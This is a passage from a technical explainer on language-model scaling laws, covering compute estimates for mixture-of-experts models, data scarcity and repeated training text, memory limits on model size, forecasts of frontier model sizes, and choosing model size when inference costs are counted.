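The most serious mistake is to use a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters as $N$. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them on each token. Calculating its training budget from the total parameters and the actual number of training tokens therefore gives a figure 33 times too high. If the token count is unknown and the budget is estimated as $6rN^2$, with a fixed ratio $r$ of tokens to parameters, the error is squared and the estimate is about a thousand times too high.

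Checking $6ND$ against the available hardware can reveal when a calculation has used total parameters instead of active ones. The South Korean company SK Telecom planned its model A.X K1 around 1,024 chips running for 75 days. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) assumes $3.84 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP/s per chip, for a total budget of $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The model has 33 billion active parameters and SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, so $6ND$ is $2.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is within the budget. Using all 519 billion parameters would give $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, twelve times the budget.

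The same plan shows the difference between FLOP, an amount of computation, and FLOP/s, a rate. SK Telecom's chips together run at $3.9 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, and multiplying that by 6.5 million seconds gives the training budget in FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, measures training in petaflop/s-days. This unit sounds like a rate, but it is the amount of computation done in a day at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

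Another version of the forecasting spreadsheet has this mistake in its labels. For a training run of $10^{29}$ FLOP, it labels the FLOP needed for one forward pass "Runtime FLOP/s of AI". It then divides the hardware's speed by that number to get 346 million AIs, but each of them would process only one token per second. At the 10 tokens per second used in the first version, the hardware could run 35 million.

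Horizon factors are easier to miss because they can be part of a formula without changing its form. If each datapoint takes $h$ tokens' worth of processing, the budget is $6hrN^2$. For a fixed budget, this divides the model size by $\sqrt{h}$ and multiplies the number of tokens the hardware can run by $\sqrt{h}$. In the first spreadsheet $h$ is 1.5, and the low figure of 1.5 FLOP per parameter nearly cancels the effect on model size. The effect on running speed remains, which is why that spreadsheet gives 4.2 million tokens per second instead of 3 million. The effect is much larger with long horizons. In one of Finnveden's examples, a model with $10^{14}$ parameters is trained for three months. With ordinary text, the training hardware could run it at about 760 million tokens per second. With datapoints an hour long, he gets about a trillion tokens per second.

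$C$ should include only the compute for pretraining, the first stage of training on ordinary text, because the ratio of tokens to parameters describes only that stage. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and uses more compute per token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts $2N$ FLOP to generate each token, $6N$ to learn from it, and another $2N$ if a second, unchanging copy of the model also scores it, for a total of $8N$ or $10N$ instead of $6N$. A developer who has $10^{26}$ FLOP and wants to keep half for reinforcement learning should put $5 \times 10^{25}$ into the formula. At 40 tokens per parameter, the model then has 456 billion parameters instead of 645 billion.

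## When data or memory runs short

The formula $N = \sqrt{C/6r}$ assumes that the developer has enough text to train a model of the computed size and machines with enough memory to run it. Either assumption can fail at the largest budgets, so the developer has to check both before settling on that size.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling on the forum LessWrong, applied both checks to the largest models of each year from 2023 to 2031. For 2028, he assumes a training run of $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP and a mixture-of-experts model with 30x sparsity, for which he takes 240 tokens per active parameter as the best ratio. The formula gives 3.7 trillion active parameters and about 900 trillion training tokens. He assumes that only 200 trillion unique tokens are available, so this plan fails the first check.

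### Splitting a shortage

Let $N_0$ and $D_0$ be the best model size and amount of text when text is unlimited, and $U$ the number of unique tokens the developer actually has. The shortage is $s = D_0/U$, which is about 4.5 in the 2028 case. Suppose the developer makes the model $m$ times larger than $N_0$ and goes through the text $e$ times (each pass is an epoch). Training then costs $6 \cdot mN_0 \cdot eU$. To use the whole budget, which is $6 \cdot N_0 \cdot sU$, the developer needs

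$$m \cdot e = s$$

Any split that satisfies this equation uses the same compute. The table shows three ways to do it for 2028.

| Choice | Active parameters | Total parameters | Epochs | Tokens processed per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only repeat the text | 3.7 trillion | 112 trillion | 4.5 | 240 |
| Split equally | 7.9 trillion | 236 trillion | 2.1 | 54 |
| Only enlarge the model | 16.7 trillion | 500 trillion | 1 | 12 |

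Nesov uses the equal split, $m = e = \sqrt{s}$. Putting $N_0 = \sqrt{C/6r}$ into it gives the size and the number of epochs directly:

$$N = \frac{(C/6)^{3/4}}{r^{1/4}\,U^{1/2}},\qquad e = \frac{(rC/6)^{1/4}}{U^{1/2}}$$

When text is short, ten times the compute therefore allows 5.6 times the parameters, compared with 3.2 times when text is plentiful. The ratio $r$ matters much less than before, since doubling it makes the model only 16% smaller. The supply of text matters more. The 2028 model would have 11 trillion active parameters with 100 trillion unique tokens, and 5.6 trillion with 400 trillion.

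The 200 trillion figure is a guess, and Nesov thinks perhaps half of it is text. The amount of usable text depends mostly on how strictly developers filter for quality. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one public collection of raw web pages holds 280 trillion tokens, and that a strict quality filter keeps 2.4% of them, or about 7 trillion. With only those 7 trillion tokens, the shortage in 2028 would be over a hundredfold.

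People have also predicted the shortage too early before. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites a forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* expects natural text to run out between 2027 and 2029.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, to measure how quickly text loses its value when a model sees it again. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an equal model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They described the decline by replacing $D$ in the Chinchilla loss formula with an effective amount of data:

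$$D' = U\left[1 + 15\left(1 - e^{-R/15}\right)\right]$$

Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, $R$ is the number of epochs after the first, and 15 is a fitted constant. Four epochs are equivalent to 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and sixteen are equivalent to 10.5. No amount of repetition raises the total above 16 epochs of fresh text. "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" recommends using extra compute to increase epochs slightly faster than parameters.

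A flaw in this formula is that it doesn't allow for repetition doing harm. In practice, a model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs, including one with 44 epochs.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* deals with the problem by leaving the Chinchilla formula as it is and adding a penalty. With $D$ counting all tokens including repeats, its simplest version is

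$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + P\,(\text{epochs}-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token, so a large model overfits sooner than a small one on the same text. In a fit to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, the constant $P$ was 0.023. At that value, overfitting adds about 0.07 to the loss of a model with one parameter per unique token after four epochs. The formula with this one added constant explained 95% of the variation among the runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula.

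The new formula also reverses the earlier advice by favouring larger models trained for fewer epochs. The paper traces the disagreement to Muennighoff and colleagues' use of constants fitted to DeepMind's runs, which explained only 71% of the variation among their own single-epoch runs. Constants refitted to those runs explained 99%, and using them changed the recommendation to larger models. Muennighoff and colleagues had confirmed their advice with a training run in which a model with 27% fewer parameters beat one sized according to the Chinchilla law. But if the borrowed constants were wrong, that larger model may have been the wrong size.

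### How good is the square-root rule?

Nesov says that a paper from May 2026 "vaguely" suggests the equal split. He probably means *Prescriptive Scaling Laws*, which came out that month. It doesn't state such a rule, but it includes three tests that allow a comparison. In each test, the researchers trained both the model that the ordinary Chinchilla law gives and the one from their own law. The number of epochs in the Chinchilla plan is the shortage $s$, which determines the square-root plan.

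| Unique tokens | Training FLOP | Chinchilla plan | Square-root plan | Plan with the penalty | Perplexity, Chinchilla and penalty plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | $5 \times 10^{18}$ | 280 million × 12 epochs | 970 million × 3.5 | 700 million × 5 | 25.3 and 22.9 |
| 500 million | $1 \times 10^{19}$ | 390 million × 8 epochs | 1.1 billion × 2.8 | 700 million × 5 | 19.0 and 18.5 |
| 500 million | $2 \times 10^{19}$ | 700 million × 10 epochs | 2.2 billion × 3.2 | 2.2 billion × 3 | 20.4 and 17.7 |

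Perplexity is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely choices, so lower is better. The plans with the penalty had lower perplexity every time. In the last two rows, the Chinchilla plan got worse when the compute doubled, because the extra compute went into a larger model and more repetition. The square-root rule matches the third plan almost exactly but makes the model too large in the other two. Nobody trained the square-root plans for those rows, so how much worse they would have done is unknown.

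Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, give a reason to adjust model size even less when text is short. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each run with one on fresh text. A token in its second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four to five epochs at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300. From these runs, they calculated that the best plan for a fixed supply of text, as compute grows, is to keep the number of tokens processed per parameter near its usual value (16 to 24, compared with 25 for fresh text) and make up nearly the whole shortage by repeating text. This works up to five or six epochs. Beyond that, within the range of sizes they studied, extra compute made the predicted loss worse however they divided it between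 model size and training tokens.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The shortages in the table are 8 to 12, beyond the point where repetition stops helping. Chai and Xiong agree that any further gains would have to come from much larger models trained on fewer tokens per parameter, the kind of plan the penalty favours. It seems sensible to repeat the text a few times before enlarging the model. A shortage of 4.5 is still small enough for repetition to help. By their results, the 2028 model should have 4 to 5 trillion active parameters and go through its text about four times.

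That is roughly half the size Nesov gives. His rule is still a reasonable guess, because the right answer has to lie between only repeating the data and only enlarging the model, and $\sqrt{s}$ is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale. The rule can't be off by more than a factor of $\sqrt{s}$ in either direction, which is 2.1 here.

#### Ways to get more out of the same text

How a developer arranges the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong showed a model each portion of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte of text. Shuffling the order within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01. Code also tolerated less repetition than prose, probably because code is more predictable.

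Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update and discourages memorisation. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws* found that making it ten times stronger than usual reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. With 500 million unique tokens and $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, the best plan changed from 5 billion parameters and two epochs to 2.5 billion and four, and perplexity fell from 18.2 to 16.6. So better training methods shift the best plan back towards repetition. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies the extreme case, where compute is unlimited, to find the lowest loss that a given model size and supply of text can reach.

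A developer can also have a model rewrite the text it already has, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried this with 5 billion tokens of web text in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They trained a model on the text, had it write new versions, and trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of both. The second model beat the best run on natural text alone at every size up to 3 billion parameters. A rewritten token takes more compute than a repeated one, $10N$ FLOP instead of $6N$, because the model also uses $2N$ per token to read the original and $2N$ to write the new version.

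*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports that, for a model with 2 billion parameters, its generated text provided 3.4 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition. A gain of that size in 2028 would remove much of the shortage, but it may not hold for Nesov's 2028 model, which has about 4,000 times as many active parameters as the model tested.

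### Sparse models need more text and tolerate less repetition

All of this evidence on repetition comes from dense models, but Nesov's 2028 model is very sparse. Jha and colleagues compared the two kinds, using models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters. The dense models with 80 million parameters could train on the same text about eight times with little damage, while mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters began to degrade at four. After 32 epochs, the mixture-of-experts models had lost their advantage and did worse than the dense ones. The damage tracked *total* parameters, presumably because inactive experts can memorise text too.

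The 2028 model may be less safe at 2.1 epochs than that standard suggests, because it has more total parameters than unique tokens, while the small models whose performance suffered at four epochs had fewer. A fairer comparison uses the quantity in the overfitting penalty, $(\text{epochs}-1)\,N/U$, with total parameters for $N$. It is 1.3 for Nesov's plan, 1.9 for the plan that only repeats, and 1.8 for one of the small models, which has 244 million total parameters, at four epochs. Nobody has tested whether the quantity applies to sparse models, let alone ones a million times larger. If it does, the 2028 model would be close to the point where overfitting starts to show, and enlarging it would be somewhat safer than the dense experiments suggest.

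Sparsity also causes much of the shortage, because it raises the best ratio of tokens to parameters. At 40 tokens per parameter, a dense model with the same budget would use 365 trillion tokens, exceeding the supply by a factor of only 1.8. Nesov accepts that sparsity helps less when text is scarce. He estimates that the 2028 model would have 30 times the effective compute of the 2026 one with unlimited text, and that the shortage might reduce this to 20 times.

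### How memory limits the size of a model

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Providers lower the cost per token by serving many users at once, so that one read of the weights produces a token for each of them. With so many requests in progress, nearly every expert in a mixture-of-experts model is in use. The memory limit therefore applies to total parameters, even though the amount of arithmetic depends only on active ones.

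Nvidia's GB200 system links 72 chip packages in one rack with a total of 14 terabytes of fast memory. Nesov assumes that a model's parameters take up half of this memory, and the other half holds intermediate results for the text processed so far in each user's request. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, 7 terabytes holds 14 trillion parameters. Two racks that each hold half of the model's layers can therefore run a model with 28 trillion parameters.

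More racks would hold a larger model, but a token has to pass through them one after another, so each rack adds to the wait. Reading a GB200's full memory takes 24 milliseconds, so reading the weights takes 12 milliseconds per rack. The intermediate results add another 12 milliseconds in total, however many racks there are, because each rack reads only the share belonging to the requests it is currently handling. With $n$ racks, one pass takes

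$$12(n+1)\ \text{milliseconds}$$

Nesov wants each user to get 80 tokens per second and assumes that the model predicts several tokens ahead, producing three tokens per pass on average. Each pass can then take up to 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds. A pass takes 36 milliseconds with two racks and 48 with three, so the limit is two racks.

The same calculation gives the limits below for other Nvidia systems. Weights fill half the memory and take up half a byte each, so each terabyte of memory allows one trillion parameters.

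| System | Year it matters for the largest models | Memory (terabytes) | Time to read all of it (milliseconds) | Systems in a row | Most total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 0.64 | 20 | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 2024 | 1.1 | 30 | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 14 | 24 | 2 | 28 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 20.7 | 36 | 1 | 21 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 20.7 | 13 | 4 | 83 trillion |
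| Rubin Ultra rack | 2028 | 110.6 | 13 | 4 | 442 trillion |

The GB300 has a lower limit than the GB200, even though it has 50% more memory. Its memory is no faster, so reading all of it takes longer, and adding a second rack would make users wait too long.

If users accept 40 tokens per second, a model can use five GB200 racks, and the limit rises to 70 trillion parameters. Storing weights in eight bits instead of four halves every figure in the last column. A provider can also spread the experts over many racks that work at the same time, as DeepSeek did with its V3 model, but Nesov doubts that this would keep the largest models fast enough, because sending data between racks takes time. He also leaves out the time for networking and arithmetic, so real speeds would be lower than he calculated.

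### Estimates for the largest models

Nesov combines the two checks to estimate the largest models that companies could sensibly train and run. He restates the totals for 2026, 2028 and 2031 in *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*.

| Year | Training FLOP | Sparsity | Active parameters | Total parameters | Memory limit | What holds the size down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
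| 2024 | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | 8x | 530 billion | 4.2 trillion | about 1.3 trillion | Memory |
| 2026 | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 8x | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 21 to 28 trillion | Training compute |
| 2028 | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | 30x | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion | Training compute |
| 2031 | $2.2 \times 10^{29}$ | 30x | 48 trillion | 1.4 quadrillion | at least 1.7 quadrillion | Training compute |

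Nobody could have run the 2024 model in the table at an acceptable speed. A developer with that budget had to build a smaller model, which needs more training data to use the same compute. At 8x sparsity, a model with 1.3 trillion total parameters has about 160 billion active ones. Using $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train it would take over 200 trillion tokens, slightly more than Nesov thinks exist. One solution would have been a less sparse model, which uses more of the limited memory for each token.

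In 2026 the best model fits in memory and needs about 160 trillion tokens, so neither memory nor data limits it. From 2027 on, memory is still sufficient but text runs short, which makes models larger than they would otherwise be.

Limited memory and high demand both favor smaller models, and both probably contributed to the small models of 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* attributes the shrinkage after GPT-4 largely to a surge in users, which made it worthwhile to train smaller models on more text.

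#### How much these estimates are worth

Nesov's figures rest on one commentator's chain of assumptions about chips, power supplies and scaling laws, and leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models. His views have also shifted. He argued earlier, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, that Nvidia's systems would lag until 2028 or 2029 for models with tens of trillions of parameters, which would hold back OpenAI unless it got access to Google's chips or another alternative. His more recent calculation allows 28 trillion parameters on two GB200 racks.

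Outsiders usually infer a model's size from how fast it generates text and what it costs. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, Epoch AI used this method to conclude that newer models were far smaller than GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. One of its clues was GPT-4o's speed of 100 to 150 tokens per second. But speed and price also depend on the chips, how many requests share them and how the provider stores the weights, so these estimates can easily be off by a factor of two or more.

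*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), by Bojie Li of Pine AI, uses a more independent method. A model can store only about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so one that knows many obscure facts must have many parameters. Li tested 89 open models of known size and used the relationship between size and factual recall to estimate the size of closed models. Alan Thompson, who keeps a table of model sizes, reports that the method gives 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. The central figure is close to Nesov's 10 trillion for 2026, but the interval is wide, and the estimate is probably an extrapolation because few if any open models had more than two trillion parameters at the time.

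The weakest assumption for 2026 is the 8x sparsity. In the comments on *My picture of the present in AI*, one reader asks why leading developers would still use 8x when open models such as Kimi K2 have gone to about 30x. Nesov answers that open-model developers have less compute and smaller machines. He argues that when memory fixes the total number of parameters, a developer who has the compute for more active ones gets a better model. But his own figures leave memory to spare in 2026, which weakens the argument for that year. With 30x sparsity and 240 tokens per active parameter, the same budget would give 950 billion active parameters and 29 trillion in total. That total is about the most that two GB200 racks can hold, and it is at the upper end of Li's interval for GPT-5.5.

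## Choosing the size when use is counted

A popular model can process many times more text for its users than it was trained on. The formula $N = \sqrt{C/6r}$ leaves out the compute this takes. A developer who also pays for inference can often spend less overall by training a smaller model on more text until it reaches the same loss. The developer pays for the extra training once but saves on every token users send or receive.

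Training a 65-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens takes $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and processing 3.9 trillion tokens for users takes the same amount again. A 38-billion-parameter model should reach about the same loss if it trains on 2.5 trillion tokens. Its training takes 13% more compute, $5.65 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, but processing the same user tokens takes only $2.95 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so the total falls by 14%.

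### The cheapest model for a given loss

Sardana and colleagues fix the loss that the model has to reach and then look for the parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$ that minimise

$$6ND + 2ND_{\text{inf}}$$

where $D_{\text{inf}}$ is the inference demand. They prove that no general algebraic solution exists for the Chinchilla loss formula, so they solve the problem numerically. Rearranging their equations gives a simpler condition, which their paper doesn't state.

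Suppose the developer makes the model 1% larger. Training and inference both cost 1% more, and the loss falls by 1% of $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}$. If the developer adds 1% more training text instead, only training costs more, and the loss falls by 1% of $\beta B/D^{\beta}$. At the cheapest point, both changes must lower the loss by the same amount per FLOP:

$$\frac{6ND + 2ND_{\text{inf}}}{6ND} = \frac{\alpha A/N^{\alpha}}{\beta B/D^{\beta}} = \rho$$

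Subtracting one from each side gives

$$\frac{\text{inference compute}}{\text{training compute}} = \rho - 1$$

With no users, $\rho$ is 1 and the condition is the same as for a compute-optimal model. If inference uses as much compute as training, $\rho$ is 2, so the model should be small enough that 1% more parameters would help twice as much as 1% more text.

It is easiest to use this condition backwards, by picking a size and calculating how much demand would justify it. Let $N_0$ and $D_0$ be the compute-optimal size and text for the desired loss, and let the actual model have $nN_0$ parameters and $dD_0$ training tokens. Then

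$$d^{-\beta} = 1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(1 - n^{-\alpha}\right),\qquad \rho = \frac{d^{\beta}}{n^{\alpha}},\qquad D_{\text{inf}} = 3dD_0(\rho - 1)$$

The first equation is the trade-off that de Vries worked out in *Go smol or go home* (2023). He noticed that it doesn't depend on the compute budget, so one table works for models of any size. The table below uses the constants from the 2024 replication of the Chinchilla fit and assumes that the compute-optimal model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

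| Size, compared with $N_0$ | Training text, compared with $D_0$ | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Inference compute ÷ training compute | Demand that justifies this size | Total compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | × 1.4 | 37 | × 1.03 | 0.24 | $1.0\,D_0$ | 4% |
| 60% | × 1.9 | 62 | × 1.12 | 0.50 | $2.8\,D_0$ | 13% |
| 50% | × 2.5 | 100 | × 1.26 | 0.78 | $5.9\,D_0$ | 24% |
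| 40% | × 3.9 | 200 | × 1.58 | 1.3 | $15\,D_0$ | 40% |
| 30% | × 8.7 | 580 | × 2.6 | 2.4 | $62\,D_0$ | 59% |
| 25% | × 18 | 1,400 | × 4.5 | 3.6 | $200\,D_0$ | 69% |
| 20% | × 70 | 7,000 | × 14 | 7.3 | $1{,}500\,D_0$ | 77% |

The best size in the example was a little under 60% of the original because the developer had a demand of $3D_0$. When demand is roughly nine times $D_0$, the best size is about 45% of the compute-optimal size, and inference and training use equal compute.

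Training a model slightly smaller than the compute-optimal size takes almost no extra compute, but the extra compute rises steeply below about 30% of that size. The blog Educating Silicon, which recalculated de Vries's figures with the same constants, found that a model at 15% of the compute-optimal size would need almost 600,000 times the training compute. Just below 15%, no amount of text is enough, because the loss from having too few parameters exceeds the total loss the developer can accept.

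### A worked case and its constants

Sardana and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects a demand of $10^{13}$ tokens at inference. A 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text uses the least total compute for training and inference, 28% less than the larger model.

| | 30 billion parameters | 13.6 billion parameters |
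|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Training compute | $2.8 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Inference compute | $6.0 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Total | $8.8 \times 10^{23}$ | $6.3 \times 10^{23}$ |

The smaller model satisfies the condition. Its inference compute is 0.75 times its training compute, and putting its size and amount of text into the formula for $\rho$ gives 1.75.

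These figures depend heavily on the constants in the loss formula. The Chinchilla paper gives the exponents as 0.34 and 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more precise values, 0.3392 and 0.2849, in comments in the Chinchilla paper's source files. Sardana and colleagues used 0.336 and 0.283, following de Vries, who had adjusted the printed values to match another result in the Chinchilla paper. The table repeats the 30-billion-parameter case with each set, and with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues got by refitting the formula.

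| Constants | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Text for the 30-billion model | Cheapest model | Its text | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 2.7 trillion | 15.9 billion | 6.0 trillion | 18% |
| Sardana and colleagues | 0.336 | 0.283 | 1.6 trillion | 13.6 billion | 4.4 trillion | 28% |
| Chinchilla, unrounded | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 1.7 trillion | 13.9 billion | 4.6 trillion | 27% |
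| Refitted | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.58 trillion | 11.6 billion | 2.4 trillion | 43% |

Rounding the exponents to two digits increases the training text for the 30-billion-parameter model by more than 60%, because a small change in $\beta$ has a large effect when $D$ is in the trillions. The last row is the best guide because it is the only one with a compute-optimal ratio close to 20 tokens per parameter. In the other rows, the larger model already has 52 to 91 tokens per parameter, so there is less to gain from shrinking it.

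Even a careful fit leaves a lot of uncertainty. For each of four published sets of training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for constants that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fitting procedure did. When they extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest training compute, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of runs. They tested only models with 20 tokens per parameter, so this range isn't the error in the savings above. But a plan for an overtrained model relies on the same constants, usually at token-to-parameter ratios where there were few runs to fit.

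### Does heavy overtraining work?

Nearly all the Chinchilla runs had fewer than about 100 tokens per parameter, but the cheapest model in the worked case has over 200. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters and 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. They did not repeat any training text.

The loss kept falling in every series, and scores improved along with it on tests of knowledge, common sense, reading, language and mathematics. This matters because the method assumes that two models with the same loss are equally useful. Increasing compute also lowered the loss at nearly the same rate at every ratio from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter.

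Only the smallest model was trained to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though. The next one, with 367 million parameters, was trained to at most 1,000, and no larger model was trained beyond 500. The 6-billion-parameter model was trained only once, at 20 tokens per parameter. For a model of 10 billion parameters or more, the evidence for several hundred tokens per parameter is therefore extrapolated from smaller models, even though the ratio is within the tested range.

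The runs also showed that the usual formula overstates how much extra text lowers the loss. Sardana and colleagues fitted it first to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter and then to all 47. For the 367-million-parameter model, going from 20 to 1,000 tokens per parameter lowers the loss by about 0.54 according to the first fit but only 0.36 according to the second, so the first overstates the gain by about half. A developer who relies on the first fit will train a model that is too small, and its loss will be higher than intended.

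The second fit isn't a good replacement for the Chinchilla constants. Taken literally, it puts the compute-optimal ratio for a billion-parameter model at about 7 tokens per parameter, although the same runs showed that ratios below 20 waste compute. None of the fits matched the longest runs of the smallest model. Sardana and colleagues suspect that the formula isn't flexible enough to describe both small and large models in such long runs. Besiroglu and colleagues found a poor fit in the Chinchilla data only at the opposite extreme, in five runs with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter.

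A separate measurement is closer to the formula. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), a study of models that reuse their layers, trained an ordinary 238-million-parameter transformer on 12.5 billion tokens and then on 100 billion, or about 400 tokens per parameter. Perplexity fell from 14.65 to 12.15, a drop of 0.19 in loss. The refitted Chinchilla constants predict a drop of 0.22. The text was different, so one could expect only a rough match.

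#### A smallest possible size

De Vries argued that a model can't usefully shrink below a "critical" size, which he put at about 30% of the compute-optimal one. A model that small needs twice as much training compute as the compute-optimal one, by his constants. Sardana and colleagues describe this as a claim that models below the critical size can never match the larger one, and say their runs give no evidence for it.

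The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because de Vries wrote that shrinking further becomes nearly impossible but also said that 30% isn't a hard threshold and described it as a region of diminishing returns. A small model's loss can also keep falling without ever matching the compute-optimal model's. According to the formula, the loss of a model of size $N$ never gets below $E + A/N^{\alpha}$, however long it trains. The minimum size that could match the compute-optimal model is therefore about 10% of that model's size by de Vries's constants and 15% by the refitted ones. The runs are not evidence for or against such a minimum. In practice, the steep rise in training compute would stop a developer well before reaching it.

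#### Damage in later training

Developers nearly always train a model further after pretraining, for instance to follow instructions, and heavy overtraining can make this fine-tuning less effective. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that beyond some point, more pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse. This happened with OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters and was pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. According to the paper, longer pretraining makes a model's abilities more sensitive to changes in its parameters, so fine-tuning destroys more of what the model had learned. A calculation based on pretraining loss doesn't reveal the problem, because that loss keeps improving.

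Developers overtrain heavily anyway. *Hyperloop Transformers* cites Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens (about 1,900 per parameter), and OLMo 3 7B, which trained on 6 trillion (about 860 per parameter). If their developers had chosen the sizes only to minimise total compute, the $\rho - 1$ condition would imply lifetime demand of roughly 185 trillion and 50 trillion tokens. That is high but not absurd for open models, which anyone can run. But expected demand may not be the only reason for the long training, since Meta used the same text for its larger Llama 3 models and many people want small models because they fit on cheap hardware.

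### Counting dollars instead of operations

One FLOP of inference usually costs more than one FLOP of training, because chips work less efficiently when a model writes. Sardana and colleagues therefore divide each kind of work by its utilisation $u$, the share of the chips' peak speed that it achieves, and multiply it by a price per operation at full speed:

$$6ND\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{u_{\text{train}}} + 2N\,p_{\text{inf}}\left(\frac{D_{\text{read}}}{u_{\text{read}}} + \frac{D_{\text{write}}}{u_{\text{write}}}\right)$$

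"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" assumes 50% utilisation for training and reading but only 1% for writing. Its average request has 70 tokens to read and 215 to write, based on a million real chatbot conversations. Training runs on chips that rent for \$1.50 an hour, and inference runs on a cheaper version at \$1.10, using eight-bit numbers that double its speed. Under these assumptions, a writing operation costs about 18 times as much as a training operation, and a reading operation costs about a third as much. Averaged over a request, an inference operation costs about 14 times as much as a training operation.

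The prices only multiply the demand by a constant, so the earlier condition still holds with money in place of compute. Inference spending divided by training spending should equal $\rho - 1$. The effect on the best size is large, as these cases from the paper show.

| Quality of a compute-optimal model with | Demand (tokens) | Least compute | Saved | Least money | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
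| 7 billion parameters | 0.2 trillion | 5.4 billion on 0.37 trillion | 2.6% | 2.9 billion on 0.93 trillion | 34% |
| 30 billion parameters | 5 trillion | 16.4 billion on 3.3 trillion | 16% | 8.6 billion on 12.1 trillion | 58% |
| 70 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 41.6 billion on 7.9 trillion | 12% | 21.5 billion on 27 trillion | 54% |

In the last row, the total cost falls from \$51.5 million to \$23.8 million. The cheapest model is trained on about 1,260 tokens per parameter, far more than Sardana and colleagues tested on any model with more than a few hundred million parameters.

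A utilisation of 1% is realistic for a server with few simultaneous users but too low for a large provider that serves many. On the server that ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writing reached about an eighth of the reading speed, not a fiftieth. The assumed efficiency affects the amount of training text much more than the model size. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model with a demand of $10^{13}$ tokens, the refitted constants give 11.6 billion parameters if only compute counts, 9.8 billion if writing is eight times less efficient than training, and 7.3 billion if it is fifty times less efficient. The training text in these three cases is 2.4, 3.9 and 11.8 trillion tokens.

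This version still leaves out how fast the model has to respond, and it assumes that utilisation doesn't depend on the model's size or shape. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) relaxes that assumption. It adds features such as a model's width to the loss formula, because two models with the same number of parameters can run at different speeds.

### Guessing the demand

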